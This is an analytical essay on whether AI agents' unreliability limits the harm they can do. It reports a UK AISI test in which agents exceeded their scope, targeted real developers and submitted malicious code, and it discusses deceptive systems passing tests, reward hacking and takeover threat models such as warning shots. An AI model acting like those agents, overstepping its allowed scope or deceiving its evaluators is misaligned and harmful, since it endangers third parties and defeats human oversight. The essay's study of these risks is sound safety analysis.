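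Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates apply only to unusual test conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

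The agent may have targeted real developers partly because it misjudged what was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent wrote in its reasoning that the website it was using was probably real, yet it appears to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test. AISI says its own analysis found mixed evidence about what the agent believed. Nobody had asked the agent to target real people, whether it did so by accident or in determined pursuit of an assigned goal.

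The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The project's maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI shut down all the runs within about an hour of the security alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days before the alert, and AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

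The attempts were also not independent. One agent left accounts and other materials on a public website, and later agents found and used them. A shared weakness makes the first formula's answer too high, but it can be too low if failed attempts help later ones.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. That makes this kind of harm easier to prevent than a skilled escape. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. These measures limit the damage from both competent and confused agents.

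### From serious harm to catastrophe

By late 2026, attacks that officials linked to AI were disrupting public services. ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) describes three cases. The European Commission temporarily shut down several applications after an attack it first detected in October. In November, an attack forced some services of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had made the attack possible. The Canadian system for issuing export permits was also breached.

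Canada restored its system within days, and the Commission had restored most of its applications by 19 November. Officials said only that AI appeared to have played a role in the Canadian breach, and did not say whether the attackers had stolen anything. These incidents caused serious harm to institutions, but they were far from catastrophic.

It is also hard to tell how often such attacks fail. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use automated tools to repeat several stages of an attack against many targets. A low success rate offers the least protection against this kind of repetition. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list compiled from published reports, includes 289 attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which AI use was stated or credibly suspected.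 The AI ran 25 of these attacks on its own, was partly autonomous in 67, and assisted a person in the other 197. The list omits attacks that nobody noticed or wrote about, so the number of failed attempts is unknown.

Sceptics can point out that capable models have been around for some time without a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the argument that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe, even though the model matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is fair evidence that a model with those abilities does not quickly cause a catastrophe, but weaker evidence about what the same model could do without safeguards, or about later models that succeed far more often.

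Unreliability should also protect better against catastrophe than against lesser harms, because a catastrophe may require many successes, and the chance of achieving all of them can be very small. Suppose an attacker has to break into ten separate systems, with a 5% chance per attempt. With one attempt at each, the chance of getting into all ten is about one in ten trillion. With 50 unnoticed attempts at each, it rises to 45%. Modest detection would almost rule out this larger attack. If attempts are unlimited but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign against that system, the attacker has about a one in three chance of getting into any single system, but only about a one in 42,000 chance of getting into all ten.

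That protection depends on the ten systems being separate. Many organisations run the same software, so one working attack may succeed against all of them. TechRadar reports that in August 2026 an attacker who probably used AI tools hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut's print software. An agent that finds such a flaw only once in a hundred tries could still give its operator access to hundreds of networks.

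## What does the comparison with unreliable humans show?

A common reply to the argument from present limits is that people are unreliable too. They forget things, misread instruments and overrate their own abilities, and some of them have still caused enormous harm. Anyone who says that AI systems are safe because they are unreliable seems to assume that nothing that often fails at long, difficult tasks can do serious damage, and human beings are a counterexample to that rule.

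People are unreliable and still dangerous, which proves that unreliability is not sufficient for safety. The comparison does not prove that every unreliable thing is dangerous, or that present AI systems are as dangerous as people. Toddlers, for example, are less reliable than adults but also less dangerous. A sceptic can therefore accept the counterexample and still think present AI systems are harmless, but she needs a better reason than that they often fail.

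She might say that AI systems are far less reliable than the people who have done great harm. This is a better argument because we can test it, but the result depends on the task. In AISI's latest simulation, two models broke into a company network in every completed run, while METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

### A cult that kept failing

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s and became an apocalyptic cult. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) drew on insiders' accounts to study these weapons programmes and the difficulties the cult ran into.

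Aum's biological programme failed repeatedly. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on a different group, counts ten failed attempts by Aum to attack people with biological agents. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo: once and future threat?*, found no reported injuries from any of the attempts, though he allows that some casualties may have gone unnoticed. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that one member fell into a vat of a supposedly deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of poisoning. Leaders also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara.

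The chemical programme also had failures. Bleek writes that the cult tried to assassinate particular people with several chemicals and never succeeded. But it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

In 1993, someone who knew the cult's record might reasonably have expected its next attack to fail too, but that would have been a poor reason to ignore the cult. Bleek observes that repeated failure did not discourage the cult and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. He concludes that a failed attack can warn of a more successful one later. In its announcement of the study by Danzig's team, the think tank that published it, CNAS (2011), quotes the team's comparison of the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, where most of the chambers turn out to be harmless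 but a few are loaded.

The case also gives the sceptic some support, because difficulty did protect people from the biological attacks. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved the problem that probably defeated it, it would still have faced several others. Trying again therefore helped very little, because the attempts kept failing for the same underlying reasons. But this protection covered only one route to mass killing. The cult killed people with sarin without becoming competent at biology, so serious harm did not require the ability it lacked.

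Aum is also famous because it was unusual. The Rajneeshee paper cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of terrorist attacks, partly because most terrorists prefer conventional weapons. One case can refute a general rule, but we can't infer from it how often incompetent groups succeed. The 20 deaths were also far fewer than in the catastrophes people fear from AI. Humans have caused catastrophes that large, such as the world wars, but they did it through governments and armies, which are much better than a small cult at catching and correcting mistakes.

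### A refinery accident

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured another 180 and caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), workers were restarting a unit after maintenance, and the written procedure required them to drain liquid from a tall tower as they filled it. Instead, an operator kept the drain valve closed while the crew pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and a nearby truck with its engine running probably ignited the vapour.

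Several conditions made the operators' job harder. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) reported that an instrument showed the liquid in the tower below nine feet and falling when it had actually reached 158 feet. An alarm that should have warned of the high level failed. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and BP had cut their training. The operator at the controls believed that someone had told him not to send liquid to the storage tanks.

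The Board therefore warned against blaming the operators alone and found failures at every level of the company. The President's Commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant reached a similar view. It called the operators' actions the major factor, but thought that poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room had made such an accident "eventually inevitable".

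Texas City is a different kind of counterexample from Aum, which did harm despite its unreliability. At the refinery, unreliable people and instruments helped to cause the harm. Workers kept making an ordinary mistake for three hours while other protections failed, and this was enough for an explosion without anyone having to complete a long and difficult plan.

The accident also shows how a good record can mislead. Crews had departed from the procedure in almost every startup of the unit since 2000 without a disaster like this one. BP was also reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, which mostly reflects common accidents such as slips and falls. The Board called that rate a misleading guide to the risk of an explosion. The rate at which an agent makes small mistakes could be a similarly misleading guide to its risk of causing a disaster.

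### Are people really so unreliable?

The best reply to the whole comparison is that people are extremely reliable where it matters. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, supports this with rough estimates of how rarely people make fatal mistakes:

| Activity | Record | Assumed chances to cause a death or crash | Implied rate of fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the US | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
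| Commercial flying | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |
| Shooting in the US | 500 accidental deaths per 10 billion rounds | 1 per round | 1 in 20 million |

The post gives a reliability of 99.997%, or about one failure in 33,000, for a text-generation model that researchers built to study worst-case performance. That failure rate is roughly 100,000 times the estimate for drivers. If these are the right figures to compare, the objection fails at its first step, because people are not unreliable in the relevant sense.

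The number of nines depends heavily on the unit, however. Nobody has counted the decisions in a mile of driving, and assuming 1,000 instead of 100 would make drivers look ten times as reliable. Drivers look much worse if we count whole driving careers. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 500,000 miles, so the same record implies about one death for every 200 such drivers. Researchers usually score AI agents on whole tasks, so it is unfair to compare their results with a human figure per decision. If a task takes 10,000 decisions and a single wrong decision ruins it, an agent that finishes the task half the time gets 99.993% of those decisions right.

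The estimates also count only the mistakes that end in disaster. A commenter on the post objects that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. Another commenter recalls reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes. If that is roughly right and an average flight lasts two hours, pilots make about 800 million errors a year, and only a handful end in a fatal crash. So the record is evidence of how well pilots, crews and aircraft recover from errors, and people may still make errors often.

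Driving and flying are also routine skills. People have spent a century redesigning roads, vehicles and training around drivers' mistakes. Surgery used to be far deadlier, as another commenter points out, and surgeons made it safer over many years by improving their tools and methods. A group building a weapon for the first time has little of this help, so Aum's record is probably a better guide to its chances than that of airline pilots. METR's human testers, who were also new to their tasks, failed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half.

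A deeper problem for a sceptic who wants to use these figures is that they measure how well people avoid killing anyone by accident. If AI systems are thousands of times worse at this, giving them the same work would cause more deaths, so the comparison makes AI look more dangerous. The post itself suggests that commercial pressure for reliability might produce AI systems that are almost always safe but still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

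Even extraordinary reliability does not prevent large-scale harm. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so one death per 100 million miles means about 30,000 deaths a year.

The post's remarks on self-driving cars are out of date, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, another forum post, says that self-driving cars have come close to human crash rates and takes this as proof that systems built on neural networks can become very reliable with enough work. That is some evidence that the gap in routine skills can close, but little evidence about how soon AI will become reliable at unfamiliar projects.

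### Where people and AI systems differ

People's main advantage over present AI agents is that they are better at recovering from mistakes and learning from them. Aum changed its methods over several years and eventually found one that worked. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents usually ignored evidence of their errors. An agent that keeps no notes between runs can also repeat mistakes from earlier ones.

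But an agent seldom works alone. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, people chose the targets and checked the AI's results. A criminal who uses an unreliable agent can notice its mistakes, change the instructions and try something else. For deliberate misuse, the useful comparison is therefore between people with AI and the same people without it. An agent too erratic to finish a project by itself may still let a small group do work that used to require a large one.

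Organisations help people to catch one another's mistakes, but they can also spread them. At Texas City, crews learned to treat departures from the procedure as normal. Organisations also do not always learn from disasters. AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists, reports that by 2025 organisations had acted on 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations from Texas City to its satisfaction (*On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned*, 2025). But it also reports the Board's finding that another BP refinery had failed to learn from the Texas City explosions before its own serious accident in September 2022 (AIHA, 2024).

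Anyone with an AI model and enough computing power can copy it, which gives AI systems an advantage over skilled people, who are hard to find and slow to train. Olson writes that Aum had little success in recruiting biologists and tried and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers. Once a model has a skill, every copy has it, and a group can use those copies without having to win them over to its cause. Copies can also work in parallel and repeat failed attempts at little expense.

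But copies of a model may share the same fault. Suppose 1,000 clerks each mishandle a different 1% of unusual cases. About ten clerks would get any given case wrong, and a second clerk would catch almost all of the first one's mistakes. If 1,000 copies of a model all mishandle the same 1%, the average error rate is the same, but a second copy would catch none of the first one's mistakes. Because the copies fail together, a shared fault could ruin an attack, but it could also turn a minor error into a widespread accident if many companies rely on the same model.

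The difference is one of degree, since people with the same training and customs also make the same mistakes as one another, as the refinery crews did. A clearer disadvantage for AI is that a language model has no body. Aum's members carried the sarin onto the trains themselves. An AI system would need people or machines to do that, but it would not need them to break into a computer network.

### Ability and motive

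Unreliability is only part of the reason people do not cause more harm. Most people who could kill many others never try, and law, fear and conscience restrain many of those who might. In 1990, Japanese police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. According to Bleek, the cult took the arrests as a sign of an imminent police raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not return to biological weapons until 1992. Global Security Newswire reports that the police were generally lax, but that their occasional actions made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. Olson recounts that in March 1995, a member assigned to prepare a biological attack on a subway station chose not to load the sprayers.

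The low rate of mass killing by humans is therefore a poor guide to what AI systems with similar abilities would do, because it reflects what people want and fear as well as what they can do. The counterexample shows only that an agent can fail often and still be able to do great harm. It does not show whether a given AI system, or the person using it, would ever try.

The same gap means that civilisation's survival with billions of unreliable people gives little reassurance that it can survive unreliable AI. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* lists arguments from human unreliability among the reasons that should not make anyone less worried about AI. Humanity's survival so far is evidence about human beings, with their particular motives and laws, and even there, according to the post, it is unclear why things have gone so well.

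Replacing people with AI could also remove some existing restraints. Bleek writes that roughly a dozen members of Aum's inner circle personally carried out its crimes. If each of 12 people has an independent 10% chance of refusing to take part, the chance that at least one refuses is 72%. If AI does enough of the work that the plot needs only three people, the chance falls to 27%. A model can refuse too, and if its refusals are dependable, every copy will refuse. But if someone finds a way around them, it may work on every copy.

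## Are inconsistent systems less dangerous than consistent ones?

The harm an AI system does depends on its goals as well as its abilities, and some researchers doubt that advanced systems will pursue any goal consistently. Many warnings about AI concern misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, perhaps with great skill. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently. When they go wrong, they may undermine their own efforts instead of pursuing the wrong goal.

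*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' errors become less consistent as their reasoning gets longer. This is only partly reassuring. Inconsistency makes it harder for a system to carry out a long plan of its own, but a criminal can run an inconsistent system again if it fails.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has a bias. One that reads two kilos too high or too low at random has variance. Hägele and colleagues split a model's errors in the same way, by asking it the same question many times. Bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average:

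error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its errors are entirely random.

Suppose two models each answer ten four-option multiple-choice questions many times, and both are wrong 30% of the time. The first always gets the same seven questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other three. The second picks the right option 70% of the time on every question and each wrong option 10% of the time.

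One way to score them is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the answer and the truth over all four options. A right answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores 2, because the option the model wrongly chose and the correct option it missed each add 1. Both models therefore have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

The second model's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), while the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, and the remaining 0.48 of its error is variance. The first model always gives the same answer, so all its error is bias.

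| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30% | 30% |
| Total error | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared bias | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula, based on the probabilities that models gave to each option, but they report similar results with the Brier score.

### What the experiment found

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The models answered difficult science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They also tried to fix software problems from SWE-bench.

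The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with length in every case, whether length was measured by how much reasoning a model wrote on a question or how many actions it took on a software task. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

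The forum post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for that comparison. A long chain of reasoning may be able to make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and is weak evidence about the models. The correlation would still be real but would be a weaker guide to how future systems will fail at other kinds of work.

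The open-ended safety questions had no correct answer to measure bias against, so the team compared the meanings of the answers instead. The meanings varied more when models reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy MMLU questions their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. (Part of the pattern on easy questions could come from faulty answer keys, which the analysis assumes do not exist. A model that knew everything would "fail" the same faulty questions every time, and its error-incoherence would be zero.)

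Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently. Finally, the paper includes Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

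RobertM, a LessWrong user, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three main settings showed a clear rise in incoherence. But those two are the survey and the artificial task, and the survey records people's impressions. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's original essay noted that a thermostat counted as extremely coherent in the survey. The evidence from real language models doing real tasks is mixed, and in its revised blog post the team now describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent".

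Averaging several answers made errors more consistent because it reduces scatter but leaves bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging 16 answers from the second model would cut its variance from 0.48 to 0.03 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### From test errors to dangerous goals

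Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

One problem with this inference is that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, while harm depends on the amount of error. Suppose a system's total error is 0.10 on short jobs, half of it from bias, and 1.00 on long jobs, a tenth of it from bias. Bias, the consistent part of the error, falls from 50% to 10% of the total but doubles in amount, from 0.05 to 0.10. RobertM made a similar complaint, with an example in which both kinds of error are tiny and nearly all of the error is variance. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would indeed be safer, because any unintended goal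 it pursued would vary across copies and over time.

That answer assumes that bias on a test question is evidence about a model's goals. RobertM points out that a weak model's consistent errors may only show a lack of skill. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry is biased in the statistical sense, but it isn't pursuing an unwanted goal. Sohl-Dickstein said he was confused by this distinction, and argued that measured trends are likely to predict the behaviour of superhuman systems better than thought experiments do. He is right that some trends in AI have held up well from small systems to large ones. But a trend in how consistently models get exam questions wrong may not predict how consistently they will pursue unwanted goals.

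A deceptive system is the hardest case. Sohl-Dickstein counts it as bias, because it would consistently bring about something nobody wanted. But if it behaved well whenever someone tested it, as RobertM suggests it might, the measured bias would be zero.

Replying under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for safety. The author proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished it from whether the errors within a single run are related. Another forum post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, likewise argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

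For agents, consistency within a run may matter more than consistency across runs. Claude Mythos 5, for example, acted against real targets in 9 of its 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute. If we treat those runs as repeats of one task and score each as acceptable or not, 79% of the error is variance. Yet in the most serious run, an agent persisted in its attack on a real software project. An agent that pursues a harmful aim for hours in one run out of five is inconsistent across runs, but that doesn't reduce the harm it does in that run.

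Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another way capable systems could fail consistently. Developers may train a system toward a badly chosen goal, for example by rewarding it for passing tests that it can pass by cheating. As the system gets better at whatever its training rewards, other kinds of error shrink, and the researchers worry that errors from the badly chosen goal would come to dominate. Their reassurance therefore applies mainly to goals that nobody trained for.

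### When inconsistency makes things worse

Inconsistent failures can be more useful to an attacker than consistent ones. Suppose a model passes an automatic test with probability p. Its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is p. Across many tests of equal weight, error-incoherence is the chance that an independent retry passes a test that the last attempt failed.

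Hägele and colleagues scored SWE-bench essentially this way, by checking which automatic tests each piece of code passed. Their result therefore means that when a model failed a test in a longer task, it was more likely to pass that test on another attempt than if the task had been shorter. On any single test, a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence, so this result was not bound to follow from harder tasks producing more mistakes, though a commenter under RobertM's post called it obvious for that reason. Passing each test at some point is easier than passing them all in one attempt, so the measure doesn't give the chance of completing the whole task. Still, if the same pattern holds for break-ins, attackers have the most to gain from retrying the longer ones.

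Inconsistency can make accidents more likely because inconsistent faults are harder to find in testing. A fault that appears every time will show up in the first test of the right kind. One that appears in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 tests, and developers may then release the system to millions of people. But inconsistency also makes copies of the system less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment. This reduces the risk of accidents that require many small errors at once, but not of accidents that a single bad action can cause.

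### Do weak systems give themselves away?

Inconsistency might still protect people from an AI system whose goal is to take control. Suppose such a system has a 0.1% chance of revealing its plan in each conversation. After 1,000 conversations, there is a 63% chance that it has done so at least once.

A sceptical argument called the bullseye framework relies on dangerous systems revealing themselves too early. It treats AI development as a race toward two targets. Developers want to build systems that have no wish to kill or enslave humanity before anyone builds a system that could. There are four possible combinations:

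| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Could not succeed | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| Could succeed | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

The framework's supporters expect almost all early systems to be in the top row. Defeating humanity would take many difficult steps, and every complex program has bugs, especially in areas its developers never worked on. A system with the goal of taking over would probably try too soon and fail. It might have a reason to hurry, since a stronger AI with different goals could be built and stop it from taking over. The failed attempt would lead people to monitor AI more closely, regulate it and pay for more safety research. These changes would make another attempt harder and the next system less likely to try.

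Whether this works depends on whether people respond faster than AI's abilities grow. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If people's response halves the chance with each new attempt, the chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds is about 2%. If AI improves faster than people respond and the chance doubles each time, that figure is 51%.

The sceptics' reason for expecting early systems to be incapable is weaker than it looks. Developers are deliberately training AI in many skills a takeover would require, such as strategic planning, persuasion, computer security and running large organisations. Bugs in those skills are among those developers are most likely to fix. The point about rivals is also only partly reassuring. If a weak system attacks because much stronger ones are about to arrive, people will have little time to act on the warning.

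Warnings may also come mainly from inconsistent or impatient systems, since a consistent and patient one might wait until it could win. A series of clumsy attempts could then persuade people that all such attempts are clumsy. The lack of a serious attempt so far is hard to interpret, because we would see the same thing whether systems were harmless or waiting.

Inconsistent failures are also easy to dismiss. If investigators run a system again and it behaves well, its developer can call the first result a glitch. People have a mixed record of responding to warnings. The AI Security Institute tightened its testing after the Mythos 5 incident, but Japanese police did not stop Aum Shinrikyo despite its years of failed attacks, and BP had another serious refinery accident long after the one at Texas City.

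### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne draw a stranger conclusion from the idea that early failures are milder. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

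They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, by delaying it.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues argue, as a puzzle, that we should not make AI safer. They ask anyone who finds this conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They suggest that a "failure" could mean an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so a botched attempt that harms nobody would not count.

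Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people, rules and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires finer control than destruction does. Even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. The optimist's position is also demanding. For example, if safety measures replace an early disaster that was certain with a possible later one that is 100 times worse, they reduce the expected damage only if the chance of the later disaster is below 1%.

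Mitigators reject the second premise because they think we can limit the damage from a failure, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures such as developing antiviral drugs, but doubt that mitigation could keep up with very powerful AI. They also concede that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage if it happens. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. The argument does not clearly count against such measures.

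Holists object to looking only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but we should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that an AI catastrophe is not certain in the way these attacks are, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

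This reply makes their argument depend on people learning from disasters. If development simply continues after an early failure, the later, worse failure still comes, and refusing the safety measure has only added the deaths from the first. But Cappelen and colleagues are doubtful when they discuss learning directly, arguing that human organisations apply lessons slowly and that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Yet a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI developers keep their models, chips and methods after a failure unless someone makes them give these up.

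The argument against safety measures is strongest if people learn a lot from disasters and very little from anything milder. The AI Security Institute's response to a harmless incident is a small piece of evidence that people can also learn from near misses. The chalk analogy also fits work on reliability better than it fits most work on safety. When an agent stops making small, visible mistakes, people trust it with larger jobs, where its remaining mistakes can do more damage.

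## Can the limits be removed on purpose?

An ability can stay out of reach because nobody knows how to get it or because nobody is trying. Developers are trying to make AI agents more reliable, so premise 3 of the argument from present limits, which holds that the lack will last, depends on how well their methods work.

Developers have four main ways to improve an existing model. They can train it further, either on examples of a particular kind of work or by letting it practise and rewarding success. They can build a better scaffold around it, with tools such as a web browser. They can use more computing power on each answer, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. They can also use redundancy, where several copies do the same piece of work and the results are compared.

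### What a finished model can gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure such improvements on a single scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. If a calculator raises a model's test score from 50% to 60%, and a similar model without the calculator would need five times as much training compute to score 60%, the calculator's gain is 5.

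Most of the surveyed methods had gains above 5, and many above 20. Preparing a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training, although some methods made each answer much more expensive.

| Method | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing power per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
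| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Training a copy of the model to pick the best of 100 answers to a maths problem | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Writing 1,000 times as many candidate programs and choosing among them | over 100 | none | 1,000 times |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They used results from the papers that introduced each method, and the researchers behind those papers had an incentive to choose flattering tests. The scale also becomes unreliable when extra training barely helps, because almost any improvement then looks enormous. One estimate for a maths benchmark was 1.2 million, and the team considered some of its estimates implausibly high. It also expected diminishing returns from combining several methods on one task. The general finding, that people can cheaply make a finished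 model much better at particular tasks, is more secure than any single figure.

Developments since 2023 support it. Step-by-step reasoning used to depend on how people worded their requests, but developers now train reasoning models to do it. The Recursa system got better at legal research just by storing notes and instructions. Zhu and colleagues propose later using those notes as training data, which could make the improvement part of the model itself.

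### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Redundancy deals directly with the compounding of errors that makes long tasks hard. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), von Neumann studied whether a machine could compute reliably if all its parts sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed that it could because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components.

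The simplest form of redundancy is a majority vote. If three independent voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 90%, that gives 97.2%, and five voters give 99.1%. The improvement is larger over a sequence of steps. A ten-step job succeeds 35% of the time with one voter per step, 75% with three and 92% with five. But voting lowers accuracy when voters are usually wrong. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

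A machine that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann therefore replaced each wire in a circuit with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and used majority gates to combine the wires in threes. The circuit then shuffles the gates' outputs at random and feeds them into another set of majority gates, which cleans up the signal again, according to *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* (2016).

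Suppose each gate gives the wrong output with probability e, and a share q of the wires entering it are wrong. The share of wrong wires coming out is e + (1 − 2e)(3q² − 2q³). With e = 1% and 10% of the wires wrong at the start, the share falls to 3.7% after one round, 1.4% after two and 1.1% after three. It never reaches zero, because the last set of gates always adds some errors, but it stays low however long the circuit is. For these gates, the share settles below 50% only if e is less than one in six. With e = 20%, it rises toward 50%, at which point the bundle carries no information.

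Below such a threshold, reliability takes surprisingly few extra gates. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) reports that, to run N gates with an overall error of at most d, von Neumann's method multiplies the number of gates by an amount proportional to log(N/d). If d is 1%, going from a thousand gates to a million raises that multiplier by only about 60%.

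So a system can be reliable even if its parts are not. But the mathematics assumes that the parts fail independently and that someone already knows which circuit to build, and AI agents often meet neither condition.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied redundancy to a language model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models had previously done well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

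The team divided the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model made a single move. The prompt gave the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned its move and the new position, which the scaffold passed to the next call. The model therefore never had to work from a long history, which tends to make models less accurate.

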